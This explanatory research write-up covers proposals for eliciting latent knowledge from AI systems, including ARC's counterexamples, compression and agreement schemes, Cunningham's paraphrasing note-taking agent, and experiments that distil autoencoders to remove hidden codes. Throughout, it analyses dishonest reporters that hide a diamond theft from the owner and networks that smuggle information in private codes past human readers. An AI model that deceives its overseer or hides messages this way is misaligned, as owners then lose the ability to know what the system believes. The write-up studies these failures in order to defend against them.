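In ARC's counterexample, the reporter tells a false story that gets the second AI to do something more useful. Suppose the predictor needs the answer to a difficult calculation. The reporter could describe a room where a computer is running this calculation, and add that what happens next depends on the output. The second AI then has to do the calculation to work out what happens next. The description uses ordinary words in their ordinary sense, and the second AI reads them that way, but the room may not contain a computer. A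 description can therefore be false even if it is readable and the second AI takes it literally.

### Compressing the state before the reporter reads it

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, along with an anonymous entrant called P, won prizes for using compression differently. Their code, Z, only has to contain enough information to answer a chosen set of questions, not to rebuild the state, and it should contain as little else as possible.

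The aim was to remove the information the human simulator relies on. If Z leaves out the details of the video but keeps the facts about the vault, a direct translator can still answer, while a simulator has to guess. Training could reward a small Z, or it could use another network to try to reconstruct the observations from Z and penalise the compressor whenever that network succeeded.

The weakness is that the compressor still has access to everything. ARC describes one that first runs the human simulator to work out how likely a person would consider each combination of answers, then stores those probabilities in the shortest possible code, Z. This meets both requirements, since nobody can recover details of the video from Z beyond what the answers imply, and Z is smaller than any code that would support direct translation because it drops everything in the state that has no meaning to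 a person.

This is worse for the owner than an ordinary human simulator. If a skilled thief takes the diamond, the compressor stores the person's mistaken belief that it is still there. The predictor's information about the theft never reaches Z, so even an honest reporter reading Z could not recover it. The words and numbers in such a code would hide nothing from the owner, because they leave out the theft entirely.

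ARC was unsure whether any network could carry this out. The most straightforward method lists every possible world and works out a person's probability for each one. With only 40 independent yes-or-no facts there are more than a trillion worlds, and a real scene has far more than 40. ARC conceded that the proposal seems to make a dishonest reporter's job harder. The outcome then depends on whether direct translation is the best compression a network can manage in practice, or whether some shortcut comes close to the ideal code with little computation. Such shortcuts exist in some settings, but supposing that one exists in general is a further pessimistic assumption.

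In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. The owner would have to work out which answers to trust, and couldn't do so from the size of Z or the score on labelled questions. Still, this is the least conclusive of ARC's objections to the encoding proposals, because it depends on a computation that may be infeasible.

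### Requiring several reporters to agree

Another group of entrants proposed training many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and keeping those that agree with the rest. If dishonest reporters fail in different ways and honest ones all give the same answers, the reporters that agree should be the honest ones.

ARC rejected the first half of that assumption. Human simulators all imitate the same person, so they agree with one another even when that person is wrong. Suppose training produces nine human simulators and one direct translator, and a skilled thief replaces the diamond with a fake. The nine simulators report that the diamond is present, and the translator reports that it is gone. A rule that favours agreement would discard the only correct answer. If training already tends to produce human simulators, such a rule makes them even more likely to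 be selected.

ARC also argued that agreement can help only if the group already contains direct translators, and that getting even one would solve most of the problem. Christiano and colleagues had explained that the owner could use one by treating a plan as dangerous if any reporter reports tampering. A reporter that has learned to imitate people would not normally raise an alarm that a person wouldn't, so an alarm from even one reporter deserves attention. They warned that this method fails if training rewards any reporter for alarming answers or for merely differing from the others.

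These objections concern mistakes that the reporters share, but reporters need not share a hidden code. If two reporters develop unrelated conventions for using the 20 synonyms, their descriptions of the same scene will use the same word in about ten of the 20 places, and will match in all 20 only about once in 1,048,576 reports. Comparing their texts would therefore reveal which choices were arbitrary, but not a false belief that both reporters had copied from people. This calculation assumes that the conventions are unrelated, and similar networks trained on the same data might settle on similar ones. Cunningham's *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* uses disagreement in this more limited way. To remove two networks' private codes, it trains each network towards the other's output and towards earlier versions of both.

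## The agent that keeps notes in human language

Cunningham, like Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, wanted the system to use the readable description in its own work, so his agent would have to use what it wrote as it planned. He described this design in his contest entry and in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*. A later post explained how two such agents might remove hidden messages from each other's notes.

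### Planning in a state nobody can read

Cunningham had in mind an agent like MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to play three board games and 57 video games without giving it the rules. MuZero plans by simulating moves. One network turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, a block of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and how the game is likely to turn out. In board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations for each search.

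MuZero never has to convert a simulated state back into a picture of the board. Its training scores only its forecasts of rewards, moves and outcomes, and Schrittwieser and colleagues placed no other constraint on what the numbers in the state mean. The network can therefore ignore details that don't affect the game, and it slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go, an earlier program that was given the rules. But someone who wants to know what MuZero predicts will happen five moves ahead has only those numbers to look at.

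### Notes between simulated moves

In Cunningham's design, training sometimes interrupts the simulation. At each step there is some probability that the agent must write its hidden state as text, read the text back into a hidden state, and continue from there with no other information. If s is the state, E the network that writes the note and D the network that reads it, the agent continues from

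s′ = D(Y(E(s))),

where Y is a model that rewords the note on the way. Cunningham pointed out that an agent like MuZero has obvious places for such an interruption, between one simulated move and the next. Other networks would need similar points at which their activations describe the whole situation.

When the agent is in use, it writes a note at every step but plans with its full hidden state. The owner gets notes to read and the agent loses no skill, but the plan no longer depends on the notes. Cunningham worried that the agent might treat a state rebuilt from text as a separate, cruder kind of state, and act on little detail when in it. The owner could then learn little about how the agent behaves with its full state by watching it work from notes. His contest entry suggested training the rebuilt state to match the one the agent would otherwise have reached, which amounts to adding an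 autoencoder's reconstruction loss.

Cunningham did not expect a perfect match, because a note can record the large, distinct facts about a scene, such as who is in the room, but will lose many faint probabilities. He thought it was enough that the agent had an incentive to make the main facts clear to itself.

### The Synonymizer and the hints

Without constraints, the agent's text would be one more private code. Cunningham's main protection against this was the model Y, which he called the Synonymizer. It takes a passage and returns a randomly chosen one with the same meaning, differing as much as possible in style and structure. "The guard left by the back door" might become "Nobody is watching the vault, because the guard went out at the rear". If the agent had used word order to signal that the diamond was fake, the rewording would remove that signal before D read the note.

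Cunningham suggested starting with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and a prompt asking for a paragraph followed by a reworded version. He wanted people to do some of the rewording too, so that the agent could not learn to exploit one model's habits. Eventually the Synonymizer might also turn text into pictures or video. It would replace any irrelevant or unintelligible passage with a fixed, uninformative sentence. This was his partial answer to ARC's example of a reporter that makes up events on the dark side of the moon.

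Research on subliminal learning offers some evidence that rewording can remove hidden signals. In subliminal learning, a "student" language model trained on text from a "teacher" model picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the text has nothing to do with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which paraphrasing the text, or shuffling the numbers in it, destroyed the signal. The Synonymizer's task would be harder because Cunningham's agent, unlike those teachers, would be trained with a paraphraser in place. The agent could learn to use whatever gets through, including false statements, which a good paraphrase preserves.

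The Synonymizer also doesn't make the agent use words in their ordinary sense. If "the guard is asleep" is the agent's phrase for a fake diamond, the Synonymizer will change it to "the guard is sleeping", and D can learn to read both versions as "fake". Cunningham therefore added hints, training examples that reward the agent for reading language as people do. For example, researchers might disconnect one camera and give the agent a written description of what it would have shown. The agent can then forecast well only if it takes the description at face value. Labelled images and videos could serve the same purpose. He acknowledged that this part of the proposal was weak and only lightly explored.

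If the hints worked, notes would have an advantage over question-answering, because nobody would need to think of the right question. Cunningham imagined an agent that protects the diamond by persuading a would-be robber not to steal it, using methods no person could understand. The owner would probably never ask about this. But an agent that needs to remember it would have to write it in its notes, and Cunningham thought it would naturally write something like "he has been brainwashed".

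Some plans may depend on things that human language can't express. Cunningham preferred to give the agent a few "free bits" alongside the text, with no assigned meaning, rather than penalise it for plans it describes badly, which he expected to reduce its skill more and more. Training should fill the free bits with the most important information that the text can't convey, and researchers could then concentrate on interpreting those few bits. StegoGAN later gave image translators a similar separate channel, though a small fixed number of free bits would limit how much the agent could send that way.

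### Why two networks would hide things differently

To deal with hidden messages, Cunningham proposed training several agents. He compared them to two image compressors, which pick out similar features of a picture but assign them different numbers. In a comment under ARC's prize results, he asked whether some form of training could remove from the answers everything that was not common to all the agents. He suggested giving one agent's notes to another, but expected that the two would eventually share a hidden code.

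The later post states the underlying assumption more exactly. For an observation O, let H₁(O) be the part of network 1's note that a person would understand and S₁(O) the hidden part, with H₂(O) and S₂(O) for network 2. Then

H₁(O) = H₂(O), but for the most part S₁(O) ≠ S₂(O).

The first half of this should hold because both networks learned their language from people. The second relies on the absence of a Schelling point, which is a choice that people who cannot communicate will both make because it stands out. If two strangers must pull the same lever out of ten identical ones, they will succeed one time in ten. If one lever is red, they will probably both choose it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies AI agents that train separately and then have to cooperate. It identifies choices between equivalent options as one source of failure, since the agents have no good way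 to settle on the same one. For two note-taking networks, ordinary language stands out like the red lever, while a private code is one of many with nothing to distinguish it.

One way to try to use this difference is to join the networks and train them together, with network 1 writing notes and network 2 reading them. At first this favours ordinary language, because network 2 can use the plain part of the notes but not the hidden part. But training still rewards the pair for passing on more information, so with enough of it they will develop a new shared code. Cunningham noted that the benefit is available only once, before the networks have adapted to each other. A reader asked why he would train the joined networks instead of just connecting them. Connecting them without training would show how much of a note another network can use, but it would not change what network 1 writes.

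Researchers had already seen language change in this way. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which one agent translates French into English and another translates the English into German. If their reward depends only on the final result, the English can drift. In earlier work, "an old teaching" had come to mean "an old man". The agents understood each other but did badly when paired with people.

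To counter this, Lu and colleagues repeatedly copy the model, train the copy on the task for a short time, and then have the original imitate the copy's sentences for a limited number of steps. The limit matters because regular usage is quicker to learn than odd conventions. They also tested the method in a toy game in which one agent describes 3,125 objects, which differ in five properties with five possible values each. Their method beat the other training methods both at the task and at keeping to the original language. This is encouraging for any scheme that uses copies of a model to keep its language from changing. But the researchers knew the correct word for every property in the game, whereas Cunningham needed to remove information that nobody had specified.

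### Scoring a note by what both networks would write

Cunningham's alternative keeps the networks separate. After a phase of ordinary training, researchers save a copy of each network, called a checkpoint. They then train network 1 to write text that its own checkpoint and network 2 would both be likely to produce for the same scene. For a note m, the loss is

L(m) = −(ln p̂₁(m) + ln p₂(m)),

where p̂₁(m) is the probability that network 1's checkpoint gives to the note and p₂(m) is the probability from network 2. Cunningham's description has checkpoints of both networks, although his formula marks only the first as one. He also wanted to penalise long notes, which would add a term such as λ|m|, with |m| the number of words and λ the weight of the penalty.

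Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so one very small probability makes the loss large even if the other is high. Suppose the guard has left the vault and a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. Both networks have detected the swap, but each has its own private phrase for it. Network 1 writes "The evening is mild", and network 2 writes "A clock is ticking". With some invented probabilities, the possible sentences in network 1's note have these losses:

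| Sentence | Probability from network 1's checkpoint | Probability from network 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard has left. | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| The evening is mild. | 0.6 | 0.001 | 7.42 |
| A clock is ticking. | 0.001 | 0.6 | 7.42 |
| The diamond is a fake. | 0.05 | 0.3 | 4.20 |

The remark about the weather now has a high loss, and the length penalty further discourages it. The third row shows why training needs the checkpoint. If training only pulled network 1 towards network 2's text, network 1 would learn to write about the clock, and the two would end up with a shared code. Because network 1's own checkpoint would almost never mention a clock, that phrase has just as high a loss as the remark about the weather. The plain statement has a lower loss than either private phrase, so if the fact is useful enough to mention, network 1 gets the lowest loss by stating it in words the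 owner can read.

This depends on network 2 also having detected the fake and being fairly likely to mention it. If only network 1 had detected it, network 2 might give the plain sentence a probability of 0.001 as well, and the loss would rise to 9.90. The formula penalizes a true discovery by one network as it would a private code, so it may remove the kind of information the owner most needs. It also fails to remove mistakes that both networks learned from people, which was ARC's objection to requiring reporters to agree.

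The formula has another gap when a note must use one of two words. Suppose network 1's code calls for "gem" in this scene with probability 0.99, and network 2's code calls for "stone" with the same probability. Whichever word network 1 writes, one probability is 0.99 and the other 0.01, so the loss is 4.62 either way, and the formula alone does not push network 1 to change its code. The Synonymizer would help because it may swap the two words before anything reads the note. Rewording is therefore better suited to signals in phrasing, while comparison between networks is better suited to statements that a note could leave out.

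### How private codes could return or coincide

Cunningham's first worry was that the improvement might not last. Training on L(m) may remove a hidden message while leaving the parts of the network that produced it largely intact. When ordinary training resumes and again rewards the agent for informative notes, the hidden message could return quickly. He considered running both kinds of training at once, with regular updates to the checkpoints, but the similarity loss would need the right weight, since too little would let hidden messages return and too much would remove useful information from the notes.

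A recent theoretical result suggests that this tension is hard to avoid. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies language models trained on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. It proves that any constraint on how far their language drifts lowers the expected reward they can achieve. The paper also cites an experiment in which penalizing unusual language made a model's reasoning more readable but its performance worse. Although these models were not keeping notes for a planner, their training, like the agent's, rewards whatever use of words works best. The pressure towards a private code would therefore remain for as long as the agent trained on its task.

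He also worried that some ways of hiding information might be natural to both networks. He thought varying the training data would reduce this risk, but called it ultimately an empirical question. In his later research plan, Cunningham listed "Schelling points for misleading communication" among the possible drawbacks. If two networks hide the same fact in the same way, the hidden message will pass for ordinary language when they are compared.

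Studies of subliminal learning conflict on whether different networks share hidden signals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that a trait can pass between two models only if they started from the same random weights, because the student has to connect patterns in the text with traits in the same way as the teacher. If so, networks with different starting weights should have few hidden signals in common. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training text, size and architecture, and found that transfer did not require the models to share any of them. This evidence is stronger because it comes from a direct test.

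Subliminal learning is a problem for Cunningham's method because each network trains towards text that the other would write, much as a student trains on a teacher's text. The method might therefore spread the signals it is meant to remove. The comparison is limited, though, because subliminal learning concerns a lasting trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, while a note-taking agent would need to signal something different in each scene.

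A commenter on the later post raised a problem with the standard itself, which is that ordinary conversation also carries information the speaker is often unaware of. The commenter attributed this to a subconscious that "wants" to communicate but has learned from parents and society to use normal language. For example, someone who answers "fine" a little too quickly may reveal annoyance without meaning to. Two networks that learned from human writing could both pick up such habits. Each would then assign high probability to the other's use of them, so Cunningham's loss would not remove them. A person who takes the notes at face value would miss these cues, though an attentive reader might notice some of them.

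### Two planned tests

Cunningham proposed starting with photographs of faces. He would train two autoencoders from different starting points on slightly different sets of pictures, encouraging each number in the code to represent one characteristic, such as skin tone or head angle. Both would probably encode extra details in those same numbers. After training them with the similarity loss, he would change one number at a time and check whether only the intended characteristic changed in the rebuilt face. A hidden message would appear as an unrelated change, such as a different hairstyle when only the head angle should change.

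If that worked, he would try a simple game with an agent like MuZero. The agent would have to keep track of some facts with a few possible values and some quantities that vary continuously, but its notes would be meant to record only the facts. For example, it might have to note which of four keys it is carrying, when it nearly always has the brass one. As with the vault's back door, accurate notes would then carry little information. The agent could use the spare capacity to record something else, such as its exact position, but it would then sometimes name the wrong key. Since the researchers would know both the key and the position, they could measure how much of this hidden information the training removed. The first experiments he reported were simpler than either plan and used binary strings. Later work used classifiers of bird photographs.

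## Autoencoders of binary strings that share only the agreed code

Before trying faces or games, Cunningham tested his idea on random strings of zeros and ones. He did this with Misha Wagner, who worked on the project part-time. With strings, researchers can decide exactly which part of the code has an agreed meaning, then measure how much other information the code carries.

### Half of each string has an agreed place

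The preferred representation in Cunningham's agenda is a code that people specify in advance, in the form of a list of numbers. For example, if researchers are confident that a network tracks whether a door is open, they might want the first number to be 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut. Training enforces this rule only on inputs where they are sure of the answer, and they hope the encoder will follow it on other inputs.

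In the experiment, the input is a string v of 2N random digits, and the encoder compresses it into N numbers, z₁ to z_N. The preferred representation is a copy of the first half of the string, so the i-th number should equal the i-th digit. The second half has no preferred representation. If v̂ is the string that the decoder rebuilds, the two losses are

L_rec = (1/2N) × sum of (v_j − v̂_j)² over all 2N digits,

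L_rep = (1/N) × sum of (z_i − v_i)² over the first N digits,

and training reduces their sum. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, rewards the pair for conveying the whole string. The representation loss, L_rep, penalises the encoder for departing from the agreed code.

The N numbers in the code can take any value, not just 0 or 1, so they can hold 2N digits by using their decimal places. Cunningham found that the encoder did this. It mapped each of the first N digits to a value close to the digit itself and hid the other N in small variations around those values.

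### Why hiding costs so little

Suppose each number in the code is x + 0.1y, where x is a digit from the first half and y is a digit from the second half. The four possible pairs of digits become 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, which a decoder can tell apart perfectly. Each number differs from the preferred representation by 0.1 when y is 1, which is half the time, so the representation loss averages ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

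An encoder that sends only x has no representation loss, but its decoder has to guess the second half. The best guess for each digit is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5 and so has a squared error of 0.25. Only half of the digits have this error, so the mean reconstruction loss is 0.125.

| Number sent | Representation loss | Reconstruction loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
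| x + 0.1y | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| x + 0.01y | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00005 |

Hiding the second half therefore makes the total loss 25 times smaller. Giving the representation loss 25 times as much weight would make the first two rows equal, but the encoder could then shrink the variation to 0.01, which would reduce the representation loss from hiding by a factor of 100. The encoder can shrink the variation only as far as the decoder can still learn to read it.

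In this experiment, rounding every number to 0 or 1 would remove the hidden digits, much as colour replacement removed CycleGAN's faint texture. But rounding works only if someone knows the legitimate values of every number in the code. A reader of the agenda suggested limiting how many bits can pass through the code instead. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a similar limit for classifiers that first predict named human concepts and then predict the class from them, because a component that predicts a concept may also carry other information.

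A limit of one bit per number would suit the random strings, because x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and so uses the whole bit. It would work less well for a fact like the state of the vault's back door, which leaves most of its bit unused.

### Training one encoder for eight frozen decoders

Cunningham's own remedy was to distil several autoencoders into one, keeping only what they encode in the same way. It has four steps:

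1. Train eight encoder-decoder pairs separately, each with both losses.
2. Freeze the eight decoders, so that further training cannot change them.
3. Start a new encoder from scratch.
4. For each batch of strings, pick one of the frozen decoders at random to decode the new encoder's output, and adjust only the encoder.

The new encoder gets no information about which decoder will receive its output, so it performs best with a code that works for all of them. Every decoder interprets the first half of the string in roughly the same way, because the representation loss trained all eight pairs to use the same convention there. Nothing trained them to share a convention for the second half.

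An example with two decoders shows what goes wrong for the private part. Suppose pair A learned to send x + 0.1y and pair B learned to send x − 0.1y, which has exactly the same losses. Let r be the amount by which the new encoder's number differs from x. If both decoders read such differences in proportion to their size, decoder A estimates y as 10r and decoder B estimates it as −10r. Each is in use half the time, so the average squared error for y is

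½ × [(10r − y)² + (−10r − y)²] = y² + 100r².

The error is smallest when r = 0, whatever y is. If y is 1 and the encoder adds 0.1, decoder A estimates 1 and decoder B estimates −1, so the average error is 2. If the encoder adds nothing, the average error is 1. Training therefore pushes the new encoder to send only x, on which the two decoders agree.

Two private codes with opposite signs are the most favourable case, because they cancel completely. Codes that hide the same digit in different numbers conflict less. If K simple decoders like these have unrelated codes and every number is in use, the best compromise still conveys about 1/K of the variance in the hidden digits. That is half with two decoders and an eighth with eight, which is a good reason to train more than two pairs.

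The remedy also benefits from there being as many hidden digits as numbers to hide them in. If the pairs hid only one digit, and each of the eight decoders looked for it in a different number and ignored the rest, the new encoder could write the digit in all eight numbers and every decoder would read it correctly. A network's state might well contain a few valuable facts and plenty of room to hide them, so this method may remove private codes only if they conflict, not if they merely differ.

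### Why the decoders have to stay frozen

A frozen decoder cannot settle on a new private code with the encoder, as *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* expected of two networks trained together.

The reverse arrangement, in which a new decoder learns to read several existing encoders, has a different weakness because the decoder may learn to recognise which encoder produced a code and apply that encoder's private convention. In the example above, a code of 1.1 can only come from encoder A and 0.9 only from encoder B, and y is 1 in both cases. A new decoder could learn this and recover every hidden digit.

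Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) had already seen something similar in *Shaping representation through communication*. They trained groups of encoders and decoders, pairing them at random at each step and updating both. They hoped that an encoder with many partners would develop a less idiosyncratic code, and this happened to some extent. A simple classifier could identify what a picture showed more accurately from these codes than from those of autoencoders trained alone. However, the gains were small, and reconstruction got worse as the groups grew.

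Tieleman and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which encoder produced a given code. On pictures of handwritten digits, it was right 84 percent of the time with two encoders and 9 percent with sixteen, compared with 50 and 6 percent by chance. On a more varied set of photographs, it was right every time, regardless of the number of encoders. They compared this to each encoder signing its codes. To prevent it, they added a loss that penalised encoders for being distinguishable.

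*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports the same pattern in a game where some networks only describe images and others only interpret the descriptions. The group reached 95 percent success without a common language, because the interpreting networks adapted to each describer separately. When every network played both roles, they used symbols in much more similar ways.

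### Most of the hidden half did not get through

The eight original pairs learned to encode the first half of the string very quickly and the second half more slowly. When Cunningham trained new encoders against the frozen decoders, they also learned to convey the first half very quickly, but failed to convey most of the second half. Their error on the second half was close to, but consistently higher than, that of a decoder that receives no information and always guesses 0.5.

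He called this "somewhat strange" and did not explain it, but the two-decoder example suggests a reason. When the encoder adds nothing to x, both decoders estimate y as 0 rather than 0.5, because the digit was always readable in their training and they never learned what to do without it. Their squared error is therefore 1 whenever y is 1, or 0.5 on average, which is twice the error of always guessing 0.5. The exact difference would depend on how each decoder treats codes unlike those in its training.

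This would also explain why, according to Cunningham, the error was no worse than guessing when he retrained the decoders. A decoder that is still being trained can learn that 0.5 is the safest answer. The caption of his graph swaps the results of the two procedures, but this explanation predicts the version in his text.

The failure to reconstruct the second half is useful because it helps show how much information the private codes were carrying. The original pairs could rebuild much of the whole string, while the distilled encoder can convey little more than the agreed half. The difference between their reconstruction losses indicates how much the private codes added. It would be about 0.125 if the original pairs were perfect and the new one guessed the second half. A low reconstruction loss from one pair cannot show this.

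### When the agreed code covers few inputs

Cunningham acknowledged that imposing a representation is trivial when it is known for every input. He therefore ran a version that applied the representation loss to only a random tenth of the strings with fewer than four ones. Strings with so few ones made up less than 20 percent of the total, so the preferred representation was available for under 1 in 50 inputs. For ten-digit strings, for example, 176 of the 1,024 possibilities have fewer than four ones, and a tenth of these is about 1 input in 58.

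The method still worked. This is the most encouraging result in the agenda, because nothing in training required the encoder to copy the first half of a string with four or more ones. It could have copied the digits only where the loss applied and used a different code elsewhere. Instead, it extended the agreed code to the other strings, presumably because copying everywhere is the simpler rule.

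The extension was easy, however, because every digit was sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 in the strings that the loss covered. The encoder therefore had examples of every part of the rule and lacked only some combinations of digits. Cunningham also got similar results with preferred representations more complicated than a copy of some digits, although the networks learned more slowly.

Even in the sparse version, the networks learned the agreed half of the code much faster than the hidden half. Cunningham pointed out that stopping training early would have had the same effect as distillation. When the representation loss applies to every input, the losses help explain the difference in speed. Suppose an untrained encoder and decoder give 0.5 for every number in the code and every digit in the output, so both losses are 0.25. Learning the first half removes 0.25 from the representation loss and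 0.125 from the reconstruction loss. Learning the second half removes only 0.125 from the reconstruction loss, and they have to arrive at a convention for it without guidance.

Cunningham did not expect the difference to be as stark in more complex settings. If a hidden fact affects the reconstruction more than the agreed ones do, the networks could learn it first. There may also be no single good time to stop training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that some useful content declines with longer training while other content keeps increasing and reconstruction keeps improving. Since early stopping or rounding would have cleaned up the strings more easily, the experiment shows that distillation can work but not that it is needed.

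### How far the strings are from the vault

The agenda depends on four assumptions:

- Researchers can define preferred representations in the situations that matter.
- Training can make encoders extend these representations in ways that match people's intuitive understanding of them.
- The rest of the information will not have a common form of encoding.
- Methods such as training against frozen decoders can extract only the information that people would understand.

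Cunningham wrote that he and Wagner had validated all four in toy scenarios. The strongest support is for the extraction method, which removed most of the hidden digits while keeping the agreed ones. The scenarios did not really test whether a preferred representation can be defined, because the two researchers had generated the strings and chosen the code themselves. In the SmartVault, someone would have to know what the predictor was representing, at least in some cases.

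The sparse experiment supports the assumption about extending the code, but Cunningham described this as a very basic kind of generalisation compared with what ELK needs. The intended rule for the strings was also the simplest one, whereas in the vault example human simulation may be simpler than the intended rule, direct translation. The string experiment cannot test this case because it contains no human observer whose mistakes an encoder could copy.

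If all eight autoencoders shared such mistakes, distillation would not correct them, because the new encoder would learn them just as it learned the first half of the string. The agenda combines two strategies from the ELK contest, usefulness to another AI and agreement between reporters. The Alignment Research Center's objection that agreement helps only if some reporters are already direct translators therefore applies to it too. Cunningham relies on compression to produce direct translators, but the experiment with binary strings does not test whether it does.

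In the experiment, losing the second half of the string also counts as a success. In the vault, the information with no agreed place in the code might be the theft. If the encoders did not extend their ordinary language to cover it, distillation would remove the hidden message without putting anything in its place, and the owner would still not know that the diamond was gone. Cunningham listed this among the drawbacks, as the possibility that the encoders would not find enough useful generalisations.

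He also had less ambitious uses in mind. Researchers could label images by a few characteristics, derive preferred representations from the labels, and distil a code in which each number changes only one characteristic. They might also be able to create neurons, the individual units of a network, that respond only in particular situations and have no additional meanings. Models that write out their reasoning have already learned ordinary language from human text, so nobody would need to write down a preferred representation for them. Distillation might then keep them from hiding extra information in plain-looking sentences.

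Even with the binary strings, quite a few configurations failed, including ones with encoders that were too weak and ones that retrained the encoders first and then the decoders. Cunningham took this as a sign that a larger system might be hard to tune even if it worked. The method also requires several autoencoders, though these could be much smaller than the network they describe.

Another problem was that a distilled encoder may keep varying its code to convey the second half, even when no decoder can use the result. A person reading the code could mistake this variation for a signal. Cunningham planned to reward encoders for marking which parts of the code to ignore, and then move on to computer-generated images, natural images and perhaps language models.

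### Random strings give private codes no reason to match

The remaining assumption, that separately trained networks will hide information differently, had an unusually good chance of holding for random strings. The digits are interchangeable, so no hiding place is better than another. With ten-digit strings, an encoder can pair the five hidden digits with the five numbers in 120 ways, and can add or subtract each one, which gives another 32 possibilities. That makes

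5! × 2⁵ = 3,840

codes of the form x ± 0.1y, all with the same loss. Which of them a pair learns depends on accidents such as its starting weights, so two pairs would rarely match.

Most real data is less symmetrical than these strings, so some places to hide information are better than others, and separately trained networks could learn to use the same ones. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a decoder trained with one image-hiding network could often reveal recognisable pictures hidden by others. Cunningham had already met this problem in *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), where he moved from strings to photographs of birds and found that separately trained classifiers hid information in very similar ways.

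## Bird classifiers that hid information in the same places

Cunningham's research agenda assumed that separately trained networks would not share a way of encoding information that had no assigned place in the code. This was almost certain to hold for random strings. In April 2023 he reported that the assumption failed in a harder test, which used networks that identify birds in photographs.

### Naming a species from its features

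The networks were concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of features that people have named, called concepts, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presented a simple way to apply this old idea to modern neural networks. In one example, a radiologist uses a model to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. An ordinary network returns only a grade, but a concept bottleneck model also gives values for ten clinical features, such as bone spurs. A radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, fixing two features reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

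Let g be the network that turns an input x into concept values, and f the network that turns those values into a class. In autoencoder terms, g is the encoder, the concept values are the code, and f is the decoder, although f only has to recover the class, not the whole input. The human labels c serve as the preferred representation because they specify what each number in the code should mean.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two networks:

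- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to predict the class from the true labels. The two networks work together only once training is over.
- In sequential training, g learns first. Then f learns from the values that g produces, while g stays as it is.
- In joint training, both learn at the same time by reducing

L = class error of f(g(x)) + λ × concept error of g(x),

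where λ sets how much the concept labels count. With λ close to zero the model is an ordinary classifier, and with a very large λ it behaves like a sequential one.

Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains, but f learns from clean labels and then has to work with g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training avoids this mismatch. Joint training also lets g adjust the concepts to suit f, so training can reward g for hiding information in them. If a slight shift in a concept value helps f identify the species, the class error falls, and the next training step strengthens the shift. CycleGAN's two translators came to work together in the same way. Researchers call this leakage when it happens in a concept bottleneck model.

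A bird classifier's concept values have plenty of room for hidden information. Identifying one of 200 species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, while a typical bird model has over a hundred concept values, each of which can vary continuously.

The joint models were the most accurate of the three on birds. They named the species correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the other two and about 83 percent for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues attributed the gain to the joint model's freedom to modify the concepts. In the x-ray task, when they gave the concept labels very little weight, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. This was a warning sign, because correcting the concepts should not harm a model that uses them in their ordinary sense.

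### Labels that a network can look up

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, known as CUB, a set of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Each picture has labels for 312 attributes, such as whether the wings are spotted. Each picture's labels came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert, so they contain many mistakes. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote. If workers marked most pictures of crows as showing black wings, every crow counted as having black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes found in at least ten species.

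Cunningham used a similar selection of 109 concepts but left out the majority vote, because it changes the task by giving all pictures of a species identical labels. This lets g recognise the species first and then look up its concepts. The model would then get high scores for both species and concepts without using the concepts to recognise the bird.

A later audit supports his decision. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the majority labels match the labels of individual pictures only about 82 percent of the time. They can differ because a leg is out of sight, for example, or because a female lacks the male's colours. A network that reported exactly what the workers saw in each picture would therefore score about 82 percent against the majority labels. The models of Koh and colleagues scored about 97 percent,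 which suggests that they inferred many of the concepts from the species.

Without the vote, the task is much harder. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from each picture's labels alone, and the best was right 37.5 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate of how accurate a model can be using only the concepts. It isn't a strict limit, because the labels contain errors and a network can detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

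### More accurate with its own concepts, less accurate with the true ones

Cunningham started from Inception-v3, an image network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He added a small network for each concept and another to predict the species from the concept values. In every run, the added networks started from new random weights, but Inception-v3 started from the same pretrained weights.

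He measured each model's accuracy twice on new pictures, once with the concept values it had predicted and once with human labels in their place. To reduce the noise in the substituted labels, he averaged them over the training pictures. His approximate results were:

| Training | Species accuracy with predicted concepts | Species accuracy with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |
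| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Joint | 70% | 15% |

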